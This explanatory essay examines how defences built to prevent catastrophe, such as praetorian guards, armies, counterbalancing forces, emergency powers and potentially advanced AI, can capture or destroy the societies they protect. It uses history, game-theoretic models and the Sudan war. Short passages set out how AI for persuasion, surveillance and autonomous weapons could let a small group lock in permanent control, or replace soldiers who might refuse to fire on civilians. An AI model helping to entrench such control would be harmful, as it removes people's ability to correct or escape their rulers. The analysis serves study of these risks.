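# Power suicide: how centralised defences against catastrophe can become single points of failure

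## The argument and the trade-off it rests on

Power suicide is the destruction or permanent subjection of a society by the power it concentrated to protect itself. The danger arises when people who fear a catastrophic attack, such as an invasion, a nuclear strike or an engineered plague, give one person, body or mechanism the decisive means of stopping it. Palace guards, presidents with emergency powers, nuclear commands and surveillance agencies are examples of such centralised defences, and an advanced AI system could become another. A centralised defence may stop the attack that people feared, but it may also become a single point of failure, the engineer's term for a component whose failure alone makes the whole system fail.

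"Power suicide" is not an established scholarly term. A related term, "self-termination", comes from Luke Kemp of Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, whose book *Goliath's Curse* draws on more than 400 societal collapses over 5,000 years. According to ZME Science's *Self termination is most likely*, Kemp counts climate change, nuclear war and AI among the threats to present-day civilisation. Power suicide is a narrower idea because the harm has to come from the protection itself, which excludes a society that destroys itself by ruining its climate.

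Centralising a defence usually lowers attack risk, the probability of catastrophe from the threat it is meant to stop, but raises defence risk, the probability of catastrophe from the defence itself. Most of the disagreement is about how fast each risk changes as centralisation increases.

### How protection turns into a threat

The argument is that a grave threat favours fast, unified action, which requires concentrated power. That power outlasts the emergency and attracts people who want it for themselves. When it fails, the harm can match that of the original threat.

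People have long recognised the need for unified action. The English philosopher John Locke used it in *Second Treatise of Government* (1690) to explain why early societies had kings. He supposed that their members knew and trusted one another and feared strangers more than each other, so they chose the wisest and bravest man to lead them against foreign enemies. He wrote that war "admits not of plurality of governors".

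Defending against catastrophe concentrates power because whoever can stop a determined attacker can usually overpower everyone else too. Djankov, Glaeser and colleagues (2003) build a theory of institutions on this point in *The New Comparative Economics*, arguing that a state with the means to control disorder "also has enough for dictatorial abuse".

Whether the power outlasts the emergency depends on the society. Locke believed that kings among the peoples of America had absolute command in war but little authority in peacetime, when the people or a council decided. Elsewhere, he thought, communities deferred to one good man with no safeguard except their confidence in him. Custom then turned this deference into a right, and the office passed to "successors of another stamp".

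Centralised defences may also attract people who would misuse them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a study of how governments might regulate AI through its hardware, warns that central stores of information attract bad actors and that corporations may try to use state power for their own ends. According to ZME Science, Kemp goes further and sees a particular threat in leaders who combine narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism. His claim is about people who already hold power, so it leaves open whether the office attracted them or changed them.

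The claim that a defence's failure can be as bad as the original threat needs the most support. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of possible routes to civilisational collapse, argues that concentration alone does not establish catastrophe or permanent disempowerment. Anyone who predicts either must explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. For example, a guard that murders one ruler and installs another has failed, but the society may go on much as before.

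### Capture, corruption and malfunction

Capture happens when an outsider or a faction gains control of the defence. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an essay on the upheavals that very rapid AI progress might bring, gives cyber-attacks on a country's military as a conceptual example. A successful intrusion can give the attacker control of the victim's forces, whereas bombing can only disable them. The essay also lists people at the companies that build a military as possible usurpers. They would count as a faction even though their access was authorised.

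Corruption happens when the rightful holders of the defence use it for their own ends. The standard example is a self-coup, in which leaders already in office use the forces they command to escape the limits on that office. Because the orders come from the proper person through the proper channel, a safeguard that only checks who is giving them will let them pass.

A malfunction can happen without hostile intent. In *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2015) describes the world's nuclear arsenals as one device with two adjustable knobs, one for its total explosive power and one for the probability that it goes off spontaneously in any given year. A faulty warning or a misread signal could set it off.

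The difference matters when people choose safeguards, because a safeguard against one kind of failure may not prevent another. Better locks keep intruders out but don't stop a president who lawfully holds the key, and selecting presidents carefully doesn't fix a broken sensor.

Copying the defence also has both benefits and risks. *Resilience via fragmented power*, an essay from the effective altruism community, gives the example of large software systems, which spread work over many machines so that no single breakdown stops the service. This works because a failed server does no harm. A second nuclear arsenal under separate command gives some protection if the first is lost, but it also adds to the risk of an accidental detonation.

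### Locke's lions and Deudney's two extremes

The defenders of absolute monarchy whom Locke was answering agreed that subjects needed laws and judges to protect them from each other, but they placed the ruler above those restraints. Locke replied in section 93 of the *Second Treatise* that they took people for fools who guard against polecats and foxes and yet "think it safety, to be devoured by lions".

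Locke supports the image with an argument about judges. People are in the state of nature when they have no common authority to settle their disputes, and they leave it by setting up a judge over themselves. An absolute ruler answers to no judge, so he and his subjects are still in the state of nature towards each other. In section 91 Locke adds that the subject is worse off than he was before he had a ruler, because he may no longer judge his own rights or defend them with whatever strength he has, and he faces a man "corrupted with flattery, and armed with power".

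Locke's remedy was to place lawmaking in collective bodies, such as a senate or a parliament, whose members would have to live under their own laws. In a note to section 94, he quotes the theologian Richard Hooker describing something close to power suicide. In Hooker's account, the peoples who first trusted everything to one man's wisdom found that what they had "devised for a remedy, did indeed but increase the sore".

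Locke's view that absolute rule is worse than anarchy is open to dispute. *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks*, an interview from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, contains the opposite judgement, that the worst excesses of Stalin's regime affected the average person less than living without a government affects the average person in Somalia. The passage gives no figures, and it compares the effects on ordinary lives, not the chances that a whole society comes to ruin.

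In *Bounding Power* (2007), the political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that insecurity comes from the absence of restraint on violent power, whoever holds it. Under anarchy there is no authority above the parties to restrain them, and under hierarchy nobody can restrain the party at the top. He therefore calls the two extremes "fundamentally alike", ranks neither as worse, and holds that governments can threaten their people as severely as anarchy does. In his theory, anarchy becomes incompatible with security wherever people can do each other intense violence, and that area has grown over time. According to his publisher, Princeton University Press, he concludes that security now requires a world government, though one built on mutual restraint.

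Deudney calls the middle way "negarchy", an order in which the holders of power check one another at every level. *The Philadelphian system* (2009) offers a historical example, the American Union from 1787 to 1861. The example is awkward because this mutual restraint collapsed into disorder after seventy-four years, when the Union broke apart in civil war.

### A model of attack risk and defence risk

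A small model makes the trade-off easier to handle. Its numbers are illustrative; nobody has measured them. Let *c* stand for the degree of centralisation, from 0 (no central defence) to 1 (all protective power in one place). Suppose that

- attack risk per year is 0.02(1 − *c*)²
- defence risk per year is 0.01*c*².

The squares express an assumption of diminishing returns. The first steps towards centralisation remove a lot of attack risk and add little defence risk, but the last steps remove almost none and add a good deal. Both yearly risks are low enough to add together. If their total is *r*, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a century is 1 − (1 − *r*)¹⁰⁰.

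| Centralisation *c* | Attack risk per year | Defence risk per year | Total per year | Chance of catastrophe in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00% | 0.00% | 2.00% | 87% |
| 1/3 | 0.89% | 0.11% | 1.00% | 63% |
| 2/3 | 0.22% | 0.44% | 0.67% | 49% |
| 1 | 0.00% | 1.00% | 1.00% | 63% |

Total risk is lowest where a little more centralisation adds as much defence risk as it removes attack risk, so 0.04(1 − *c*) = 0.02*c*, which gives *c* = 2/3. Total risk is the same at *c* = 1/3 as at full centralisation (*c* = 1).

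At the best level of centralisation, the defence itself accounts for two thirds of the remaining danger. A society can therefore be in more danger from its defences than from outside threats without having centralised too far. Even at that level, these curves imply roughly even odds of disaster within a century.

Djankov and colleagues draw a similar trade-off as a curve. One axis measures what a society loses through dictatorship, meaning expropriation by the state and its agents. The other measures losses through disorder, such as theft, murder and broken agreements among private persons. Each institution is a point on the curve, and the efficient one has the smallest sum of losses. Thomas Hobbes, writing in 1651, feared disorder most, and they place him at the absolutist extreme. They think extreme solutions generally do worse than mixed ones. That conclusion depends partly on the curve's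 shape, which they take from standard economic theory, much as the squares above build it in. The losses they consider are also mostly ones a society can survive and correct, whereas a catastrophe may allow no second attempt.

Their point that some societies have better curves than others also carries over well. In their example, Sweden could go to either extreme and still get decent results, while Albania could strike a perfect balance and still leave property insecure. A safer defence justifies more centralisation. In the model, halving the defence curve to 0.005*c*² moves the best point to *c* = 0.8 and cuts the century risk from 49 to 33 per cent. Threshold authorisation, a rule that at least *k* of *n* keyholders must consent to an action, might achieve this halving.

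### Unknown curves, permanent capture and dismantling

Real planners do not know the curves. With attack risk at *a*(1 − *c*)² and defence risk at *bc*², the best choice is *c* = *a*/(*a* + *b*), which depends on the ratio of two guesses. Suppose a government settles on *c* = 2/3 because it believes *b* to be 0.01, and the true value is 0.04. Its yearly total is then 2 per cent, the same as with no defence at all. When *b* is uncertain, high possible values also have a large effect on the best choice. A planner who gives equal odds to *b* being 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1 has an average of 0.037 and should choose a *c* of about 0.35 to minimise the expected yearly risk. If the curves are instead straight lines with the same endpoints, full centralisation gives the lowest total.

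The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2008), gave a 5 per cent probability that a world totalitarian government would emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand, though he admitted he was guessing. Spread evenly over the first millennium, that is about 0.005 per cent a year, far below the 0.44 per cent in the table. The two figures measure different things, because his scenario is worldwide and extraordinarily long-lived, and his estimate does not assume that anyone has built the central defence. Still, the gap is a reason not to put much trust in the illustrative numbers as forecasts.

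Yearly risks also leave out how long the harm lasts. Capture of the defence becomes lock-in when the people living under it can no longer reverse it. At the defence risk for *c* = 2/3, ignoring attacks, if each capture by a hostile group lasts ten years on average, the society will be under such a group's control about 4 per cent of the time. If capture is permanent, the chance of living under it after a century is about 36 per cent. A planner who regards permanent capture as twice as bad as a successful attack should count defence risk double, which lowers the best *c* from 2/3 to 1/2. If an attack would mean extinction, while a tyranny would eventually fall, the planner should give more weight to attack risk instead.

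Past tyrannies did fall, and in an earlier Econlib post (2005) Caplan explained why. He argued that totalitarian regimes last only if each generation of leaders finds committed successors. As long as free countries exist beside them, these regimes must either expose those successors to demoralising outside influences or fall behind their rivals. He therefore worried about any technology that solves the problem of succession, and about movement towards world government, which would remove the rivals. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) names candidates for such technology, arguing that AI systems for persuasion and surveillance, together with autonomous weapons, could let a small group make its control over society permanent. These arguments describe how the old limits might stop working, but don't estimate how often that would happen.

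Dismantling the defence after use affects the risk of catastrophe more than any fine adjustment of *c*. Suppose the threat lasts ten years and then disappears. A society with no central defence has an 18 per cent chance of catastrophe. If it centralises to *c* = 2/3, the chance is 6.5 per cent if it dismantles the defence when the threat ends, but 37 per cent, about twice the risk with no central defence, if it keeps the defence for the rest of the century. If everyone knows from the start that the defence will stay, the best choice is only about one sixth of full centralisation, so a credible end date allows much stronger measures while the threat lasts.

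### Threats that leave no decentralised option

All of this assumes that a society with weak central protection has some chance of surviving. The strongest objection is that, against certain threats, it has none. *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?*, an essay by someone working on the spread of dangerous AI capabilities, describes how this could happen. Advanced AI may make ultra-destructive weapons cheap, and the cost of training such AI falls quickly. The longer a society lets the capability spread, the more invasive and less effective enforcement becomes, until a few people can destroy everyone. The best-known version of this worry is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, though a comment on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* points out that he also weighs the downsides of surveillance and global governance.

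*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) provides a way to quantify the objection. *E* is the number of actors able to end civilisation, and *P* is the probability that any one of them does so in a given period. If they act independently, civilisation survives the period with probability (1 − *P*)ᴱ. The paper puts *E* for nuclear weapons at about two, the leaders of the United States and Russia, although the designs are comparatively well known. Two actors with a yearly *P* of 1 per cent each produce the 2 per cent attack risk in the table. A million actors with a yearly *P* of one in a million each produce a risk of 63 per cent. Reducing that total to 1 per cent would require a *P* of one in a hundred million for each actor, and no society has a way of making people that reliable. The formula assumes that the technology always works once triggered, so it leaves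 out every defence that might limit the damage.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that such defences are unlikely to make central control unnecessary, because they would have to work against every weapon of mass destruction, and some future technologies may be much easier to turn into weapons than to defend against. It adds that faster work on defences might still remove some of the risks.

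The model can also represent this case if attack risk is 0.02(1 − *c*¹⁰), which barely falls until central control is nearly complete. The total risk is 2.4 per cent at *c* = 2/3 and 2.1 per cent at *c* = 0.9. Both are worse than the 2 per cent of doing nothing, because the society has taken on the dangers of a powerful defence and gained little protection. Locke's and Deudney's middle way would therefore be the worst choice available, and only something close to full centralisation would bring the total down to 1 per cent.

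*Resilience via fragmented power* argues the opposite, that a small group can neither dominate nor destroy a world of fragmented power. This is plausible for weapons that only a large state can build, but it fails for a weapon that any of ten thousand small groups could make, because dispersing power then increases the number of people who can kill everyone. The disagreement therefore depends largely on which kind of weapon one expects.

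Even where the objection holds, and a threat requires that somebody be able to stop every attacker on earth, it does not settle whether one person should be able to give the order. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that preventing the death of all humanity requires the power to prevent it to exist somewhere, "whether centralized or decentralized".

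Evidence could narrow the dispute. To estimate the risk of attack, it would help to know how many groups could build and deliver a given weapon, how that number changes as costs fall, and how often people with the means have tried. Tests of vaccines, filters and other protections would show whether people could survive each weapon without central control. The best guide to the risk from defences is how often existing guards, governments and military commands have turned on the people they served, how many accidents they have nearly had, and whether emergency powers ended on schedule.

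## Armies and guards that can overthrow those they protect

The emperor Augustus created the Praetorian Guard to protect himself and his successors. Because the legions served mostly on the frontiers, the guard was the strongest force near the capital. According to the biographer Suetonius, Augustus kept no more than three of its units, called cohorts, in Rome and quartered the others in nearby towns. His successor, Tiberius, gave up this precaution. In about AD 23 the guard's commander, Sejanus, brought all the cohorts together in one camp at the edge of the city. The historian Tacitus records the official reasons: scattered soldiers got out of hand, a united force could respond faster in an emergency, and discipline would be stricter away from the city's temptations. Tacitus thought these were pretexts, and that Sejanus wanted the soldiers to see their own strength and everyone else to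 fear it.

In AD 193 the guards killed the emperor Pertinax, who had ruled for less than three months and had tried to restore discipline among them. About two hundred of them walked into the palace with drawn swords. Cassius Dio, a senator at the time, thought Pertinax could have stopped them with the other troops at hand, but Pertinax went out to reason with them. The guards then took bids for the throne at their camp. Pertinax's father-in-law offered 20,000 sesterces a man, and a rich senator, Didius Julianus, won with 25,000.

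Julianus ruled for 66 days. Septimius Severus, who commanded legions on the Danube, marched on Rome, and the guard that had sold Julianus the throne could not defend him. Severus dismissed every guardsman and filled a new guard with men from his own legions. In 222 that new guard killed the emperor Elagabalus.

### A protector that is both strong and obedient

Roman emperors faced a problem that Feaver (1996) described in general terms in *The Civil-military Problematique*. A society needs armed forces that are strong enough to defeat its enemies and that will obey it, but the stronger they are, the more dangerous their disobedience becomes. Feaver (2025) returned to the problem in *Right or Wrong?* and added that forces larger than needed to defeat the enemy are themselves a threat.

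The political scientist Samuel Huntington and the sociologist Morris Janowitz gave the two best-known answers to this problem. Both relied on military professionalism, the idea that officers with a strong professional ethic will stay out of politics. Feaver found neither answer attractive. Professionalism also explains little if people call officers professional only when they obey.

### The general's choice between loyalty and a coup

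A general who overthrows the government inherits its enemies. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) used a mathematical game to test the usual view of coups and found that this view overlooks the inherited threat. The usual view is that a serious threat forces a ruler to build a strong army, and a strong army makes a coup more likely.

The game has two players, a ruler and a general. The ruler moves first, choosing which social group the general comes from, how competent he is and how many resources he receives. The general then stays loyal or attempts a coup. Finally, an enemy attacks, and whoever holds power has to fight it. The enemy can be a foreign state or a rebel movement, as long as it threatens the survival of whoever governs.

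Holding power is worth 1, and death, prison or defeat is worth 0. A loyal general who survives the enemy receives *b*, a value between 0 and 1 that represents what his group gains from the existing order. A coup costs him *c*, whether or not it succeeds. Let *S* be the army's strength, meaning the general's competence multiplied by his resources. The ruler's own guards have a strength of 1, and the enemy has a strength of *T*. Each side's chance of winning a fight is its share of the combined strength, so

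- a coup succeeds with probability *S*/(*S* + 1)
- the army defeats the enemy with probability *S*/(*S* + *T*).

A loyal general only has to defeat the enemy, so his expected payoff is *b* × *S*/(*S* + *T*). A rebel must also win his coup, so its value to him is the chance that it succeeds, times the chance of surviving the enemy, times the prize of 1, minus the cost *c*.

The table gives a simplified example, with *b* = 0.25 and *c* = 0.30 taken from McMahon and Slantchev's illustrations. The army's strength is set at 4, so a coup has an 80 per cent chance of success.

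| Enemy strength *T* | Chance of defeating the enemy | Value of loyalty | Value of a coup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 67% | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 50% | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| 12 | 25% | 0.06 | −0.10 |

The general rebels when the enemy is weak and stays loyal once the enemy's strength passes about 3.3. A stronger enemy reduces the value of both choices, but the penalty for staging a coup stays at 0.30. Without that fixed penalty, this general would rebel however strong the enemy was, because an 80 per cent chance of the whole prize is better than a certain quarter of it.

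Privilege also makes a general more loyal. If *b* rises from 0.25 to 0.5, the same general stays loyal whatever the enemy's strength. McMahon and Slantchev therefore expect rulers to choose commanders from the groups that gain most from the regime, as Saddam Hussein did with Sunni Arabs from around his home town of Tikrit.

When the enemy is stronger, the ruler can build a stronger army without a rebellion, but there is still a limit. With these figures, the strongest army that will not rebel has a strength of 2.2 when the enemy's is 1, and 4.5 when the enemy's is 4. If the ruler raises the army's strength to 8 against an enemy of 4, the general rebels again.

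### When only the general knows the threat

A ruler who knows the enemy's strength can always keep the army just below the level at which it would rebel. No coups happen in this version of the game, although the ruler may have to accept a weaker defence. McMahon and Slantchev therefore attribute coups to the ruler's uncertainty about the enemy's strength. Armies specialise in assessing threats, so generals often know more about the enemy than the government does.

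Suppose the ruler overestimates the enemy, expecting a strength of 4 and building an army to match when the enemy's real strength is 1. If only the general knows this, his situation is the one in the first row of the table, and he attempts a coup. If the ruler instead underestimates the enemy, expecting a strength of 1 when it is really 4, and keeps the army at 2.2, the army stays loyal but has only a 35 per cent chance of winning. An army of 4 would have had a 50 per cent chance.

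McMahon and Slantchev conclude that uncertainty about a threat endangers rulers more than its severity does. They expect this uncertainty to grow during a long peace, when there is no fighting to bring the two sides' estimates of the threat closer together. By the same reasoning, uncertainty should be greatest about a catastrophe that has never happened, such as an attack with an engineered plague. In that case, the public may depend on the defenders for nearly everything it knows about the danger.

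Some evidence supports the link between threats and loyalty. McMahon and Slantchev cite a study by Piplani and Talmadge, which found that coups are less likely when a country is at war, and one by Arbatli and Arbatli, which found the same for international crises. The model fits these findings, but so do simpler explanations. An army at the front has fewer opportunities to seize the capital, and plotters are less sure who will join them. Nor does a serious threat guarantee loyalty. Mali's army overthrew the president in March 2012, during a Tuareg rebellion.

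The game also ends once someone has fought the enemy, whereas real governments have to live with the army afterwards. McMahon and Slantchev point out that a sudden peace would give a strong army less reason to be loyal, so a ruler might prefer to keep hostilities going. This complicates the case for dismantling a defence once the threat has passed, because its commanders may be most tempted to rebel when the government wants to disarm them.

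In *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, Paine adds another form of disloyalty, in which the army declines to defend the ruler. A competent army can often survive a change of regime intact, so it may have little reason to fight a popular uprising on the ruler's behalf. The model leaves this out by assuming that a general defeated by the enemy loses everything. In Tunisia in 2010–11, army officers refused to use force against civilians to save President Ben Ali, and his regime collapsed. Such a refusal can protect the public, but this safeguard would disappear if AI systems replaced the soldiers.

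### Rival forces as protection against coups

Many rulers try to protect themselves from the army by creating other armed forces outside its command, such as presidential guards, militarised police and militias. Political scientists call this counterbalancing. Saddam Hussein had the Republican Guard, the Special Republican Guard and the Fedayeen Saddam. India's early governments after independence invested in internal security forces for the same purpose.

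The political scientist Erica De Bruin studied whether counterbalancing works. De Bruin (2021) explains in *6+1 Questions* that many earlier studies concentrated on rulers who had counterbalanced and stayed in power, which made it hard to tell whether the extra forces had saved them. She used more than 2,200 documents, memoirs, news reports and other sources to record the security forces of 110 countries over fifty years, and compared coups that failed with coups that succeeded. She also studied sixteen coup attempts in detail, twelve of which had failed.

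Her main result favours counterbalancing. In Good Authority's *Trump wants Venezuela’s military to remove its president*, she writes that a coup is almost twice as likely to fail when the ruler has at least three separate security forces as when those forces are more unified. A country's military strength is unlikely to explain the difference, because it correlated only weakly with both counterbalancing and the success of coups.

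*Preventing Coups d'état* (De Bruin, 2018) found that rival forces stop coups mostly by giving some soldiers a reason to resist, rather than by keeping commanders apart, which could make a coup harder to organise. Members of a presidential guard know that a new military government would probably disband them or place them under the army, so even those who dislike the ruler have a reason to fight. A guard can also protect the ruler from capture. Austin Matthews studied 387 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017 and found that plotters who captured the leader were much more likely to succeed, and that an independent presidential guard made capture much less likely.

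However, counterbalancing does not seem to deter officers from attempting coups. *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, The Strategy Bridge's review of De Bruin's 2020 book, reports that creating a new force raises the risk of a coup attempt in the following year. Officers resent a rival that competes with them for money and recruits. The type of force seems to matter. The risk rises after rulers create militias and intelligence services, but De Bruin found no significant change after they create presidential guards or militarised police. She acknowledges that causation could run the other way, because rulers who already expect a coup have the most reason to create new forces.

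Counterbalancing can provoke more coup attempts and still make a ruler less likely to lose power. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it nearly doubles the failure rate of coups, from 35 to 65 per cent. The success rate then falls from 65 to 35 per cent, and the number of attempts would have to rise by about 86 per cent to cancel the benefit. Some researchers doubt that the benefit is this large. A reviewer for PRIO, the Peace Research Institute Oslo, writes that his own research left him unimpressed with counterbalancing as a way of preventing coups, and asks how De Bruin's results would change with other measures of it.

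The extra forces can also turn a coup into a civil war. De Bruin found that coup attempts seldom lead to civil war, but that such forces make it more likely. She compares two coups in the Dominican Republic, a bloodless one in 1963 and one in 1965 that grew into a civil war. Soldiers with a reason to resist a coup may also have a reason to keep fighting after it, and the danger would be far greater if they controlled nuclear weapons. De Bruin concludes that counterbalancing may leave a regime less secure overall. Jonathan Powell found that measures against coups do prevent them, but that authoritarian leaders are more likely to face an insurgency when they use such measures heavily and the risk of a coup is high.

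### Sudan's Rapid Support Forces

Sudan's Rapid Support Forces (RSF) grew out of Arab militias known as the Janjaweed, which the government of Omar al-Bashir used as a cheap way to fight rebels. The government turned to them in 2003, after rebels in the western region of Darfur seized an air force base. The political scientist Brandon Bolte, writing in 2023, describes the campaign that followed as genocidal and puts the deaths at more than 200,000. A 2006 peace agreement required the militias to disarm, and several leaders revolted, among them Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti. The government fought him until he agreed to negotiate, won him back with weapons and money, and later reorganised his men into the RSF.

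After South Sudan became independent in 2011, Bashir built up the RSF and the intelligence service as counterweights to the army, according to The Conversation's *Sudan armed forces are on a path to self-destruction*. Bolte writes that he regarded the RSF as his "praetorian guard" and removed it from the intelligence service's command. The RSF also fought in Yemen at his invitation, and it took over much of Sudan's gold trade. This gave Hemedti his own income and foreign contacts. In McMahon and Slantchev's model, the ruler keeps the general in check by controlling the general's resources, and Bashir had largely lost this control.

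In 2019 the Rapid Support Forces (RSF) joined Sudan's army in overthrowing President Omar al-Bashir. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Ambivalence About Sudan’s Conflict* (2023) argues that the joint coup left two autonomous armed forces in the capital, with unclear lines of authority between them and the civilian government, and made a struggle for power inevitable. Kurtz's *Power Relations in Sudan after the Fall of Bashir* (2024) holds that competition among the security forces also made it possible to form a transitional government that included civilians. In October 2021, however, the army and the RSF together removed the civilians from power.

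The two forces then fell out over plans to integrate the RSF into the army, which GIGA, a research institute in Hamburg, places at the core of the conflict. Both forces were formally under the army's commander, General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, but integration meant that Hemedti would lose his independence. Fighting broke out in Khartoum on 15 April 2023.

Bolte argues that governments can avoid this outcome by monitoring their militias and limiting what they can do. But a weak state facing a strong rebellion needs its militias too much to restrain them. The militias know that the state may get rid of them later, so they use the emergency to gain the weapons and money to resist.

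Both sides have taken territory since then. ACLED's *Two years of war in Sudan* (2025) reports that the army announced full control of Khartoum on 26 March 2025. The RSF took El Fasher, the capital of North Darfur, that October and the Heglig oil field in December, according to allAfrica's *Sudan Timeline October-December 2025*.

By mid-November 2026, the army was advancing through West Kordofan towards the RSF-held city of Al Nuhud, and RSF commanders were defecting, according to The National's *Al Burhan's forces push towards RSF stronghold* (2026). Pan-African News Wire's *Fighting Intensifies as Sudan’s Warring Parties Both Claim Control of Blue Nile* (2026) reports that both sides were claiming territory in Blue Nile state, in the south-east, at the end of the month. The Rio Times' *Sudan Army Claims New Gains in Kordofan* (2026) found no confirmed truce. The RSF had publicly accepted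 a proposal a year earlier, but the army had not signed.

Aid organisations cited by The National estimate that at least 59,000 people have died and around 14 million have been displaced, with famine in parts of the country. The UN has accused both sides of war crimes. Rivalry over gold and other resources, ethnic tensions and foreign support have all fed the war, so counterbalancing alone does not explain it. But the force that Bashir strengthened to protect himself from a coup helped carry one out and went on to fight a war that has harmed Sudanese society far more than the loss of one ruler.

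### What rulers lose on the battlefield

Protecting against coups can weaken the defence an army provides, because the simplest way to keep an army from rebelling is to give it fewer resources. In the earlier example, if the ruler could trust the general, the best army against an enemy of strength 1 would have a strength of 3. To be safe from the general, the ruler has to limit its strength to 2.2, which lowers the chance of defeating the enemy from 75 to 69 per cent. McMahon and Slantchev give the real example of Muammar Gaddafi, who took power in Libya through a coup and deliberately kept his army weak.

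Other precautions weaken armed forces in ways that don't appear in a budget. Rulers split up units, stop their commanders from talking to one another directly, and fund rival forces. These measures make it harder to coordinate a conspiracy, but also a large military operation.

Researchers disagree about whether rulers also sacrifice competence. A common view is that they promote loyal officers over able ones, and Iraq's invasion of Iran in 1980 is the usual example. Many of the officers Saddam Hussein had chosen from his own circle proved incompetent. Their forces advanced so slowly that Iran's army, still disorganised after the 1979 revolution, had time to recover and push them back.

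McMahon and Slantchev dispute this reading. They argue that a ruler is better off with an able general and fewer resources than with an incompetent one who wastes them, and that Saddam Hussein at first believed good party members would make good commanders. When the war proved him wrong, he replaced many of them and the army improved. If he had feared competence itself, we would expect him to have removed the successful generals after the war. Of the 27 men in his high command in 1987 and 1988, at least 19 had kept their posts or been promoted by 1990 or 1991. The sample is small and covers only the first few years of peace, so it is evidence against a general purge but can't show how he would have treated these men later.

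Saddam Hussein could correct his mistake because the war lasted eight years. A single catastrophic attack may leave no time to replace commanders after the defence first fails.

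## Emergency powers in Rome, Weimar Germany and South Korea

Emergency powers let a government set aside ordinary law during a crisis, for example by suspending rights, legislating by decree or putting soldiers in charge of public order. A president who has them may be able to seize power just by signing a decree, whereas a general would have to break the law. Almost every state has emergency powers in some form, because going without them is also dangerous.

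In *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948), the best-known defence of emergency powers, the American political scientist Clinton Rossiter set out the dangers of doing without them. Democracies divide power and debate before they act, which makes them slow. In a war or a rebellion, a government that keeps to its ordinary rules may be destroyed, and officials who see this coming will probably break the rules. Machiavelli described the same choice in his *Discourses*. He thought breaking the law did harm even when it saved the republic, because people with worse motives could later cite the precedent. Abraham Lincoln faced this choice in April 1861, at the start of the American Civil War, when Congress was not in session. He suspended habeas corpus, a prisoner's right to have a judge examine his detention, on his own authority. Congress did not authorise the suspension until 1863.

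Rossiter proposed writing emergency powers into law beforehand and attaching limits to them. He listed eleven conditions, including that the person who will hold the powers should not decide when the emergency begins or ends, that every grant of power should provide for its own end, and that no measure should have permanent effects. He wanted governments to centralise heavily while the threat lasted and then dismantle the centralised defence.

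The table compares the rules in three states, including two later changes that removed important limits. The consuls were Rome's two heads of government, and the Reichstag was Germany's parliament.

| Design | Who declares the emergency | Who holds the powers | When they expire | Who can end them early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Rome | A consul, on the Senate's advice | A dictator named by the consul | When the task is done, or after six months | The dictator, by resigning |
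| Rome under Sulla, 82 BC | A popular assembly, after Sulla's army had taken the city | Sulla | No date | Sulla |
| Germany, Article 48 (1919) | The president, with the chancellor's signature | The president, and in practice the chancellor | No date | The Reichstag, by majority vote |
| Germany, Enabling Act (1933) | The Reichstag, by a two-thirds vote | The cabinet | After four years, or on a change of government | The Reichstag, by repealing the act |
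| South Korea (1987 constitution) | The president, after discussion in cabinet | The president and a military commander | No fixed date | The National Assembly, by a majority of all members |

### The Roman dictatorship

Roman voters elected two consuls each year, and either consul could block the other. This protected the republic from a single ruler but was dangerous in a war, so in an emergency the Senate could ask a consul to name a dictator. The dictator had no equal to block him, and the consuls stayed in office under his orders. He was given a particular task and was expected to resign once he finished it. The historian Livy tells how Cincinnatus left his farm in 458 BC, defeated an enemy army and resigned on the sixteenth day. Livy wrote more than four centuries later, and much of the story may be legend.

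The Romans appointed dozens of dictators over about three centuries, some of them only to hold an election. Ancient writers record no dictator in that period who made his rule permanent. The six-month limit on the office helped, but so did other restraints. A dictator depended on the Senate for money, and his soldiers were citizens who expected to go home after the campaign. When his term ended, he had to live among rivals who would hold high office themselves. These restraints mattered because nobody had a regular way to dismiss a dictator early.

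A dictator's six-month term was long enough for a war near Rome but too short for one overseas. During the wars with Carthage, the Romans came to rely on extending the terms of ordinary commanders instead. They appointed no dictator for 120 years after 202 BC.

Lucius Cornelius Sulla revived the title of dictator in 82 BC, after his army had captured Rome in a civil war and both consuls had died. A new law made him dictator to write laws and restore the state, approved everything he had already done and allowed him to put citizens to death without trial. The law removed the limited task and the six-month term, and no consul had freely chosen him. Sulla resigned within about three years, though the law did not require him to.

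Julius Caesar first held the dictatorship in 49 BC, for eleven days, mainly to conduct elections. He received it for ten years in 46 BC and for life in early 44 BC. A group of senators murdered him within weeks, and the consul Mark Antony then passed a law abolishing the office. The law did not restore the republic. Augustus later refused the title of dictator but gained similar control by combining the powers of several other offices.

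The legal changes were only part of the problem, because by Sulla's time soldiers looked to their own general for land and money. Sulla controlled Rome before the assembly voted, and a six-month limit would have been hard to enforce if his army had refused to disband.

### Article 48 before Hitler

Germany's Weimar constitution of 1919 gave emergency powers to the president, whom voters elected for seven years. Under Article 48, he could take the measures needed to restore public order if it was seriously disturbed or endangered. He could use the army and suspend seven basic rights, including personal liberty, free expression and freedom of assembly. He had to inform the Reichstag immediately and revoke the measures if it demanded this. The article called for a law to settle the details, but the Reichstag never passed one.

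Article 25 seriously weakened the Reichstag's power to revoke a decree. It allowed the president to respond to a hostile vote by dissolving the Reichstag, and he then had sixty days in which to hold an election.

Friedrich Ebert, the first president, invoked Article 48 on 136 occasions by the usual count. In 1923 Germany faced hyperinflation, a communist rising in Hamburg and Hitler's attempted coup in Munich. Ebert gave executive power to the army's commander, Hans von Seeckt, who handed it back in early 1924. The episode is some of the best evidence for Rossiter's position, because a weak democracy used extraordinary powers to survive and then returned to ordinary government. But Ebert also used the article for economic measures, which gave later governments a precedent for using it when there were no riots.

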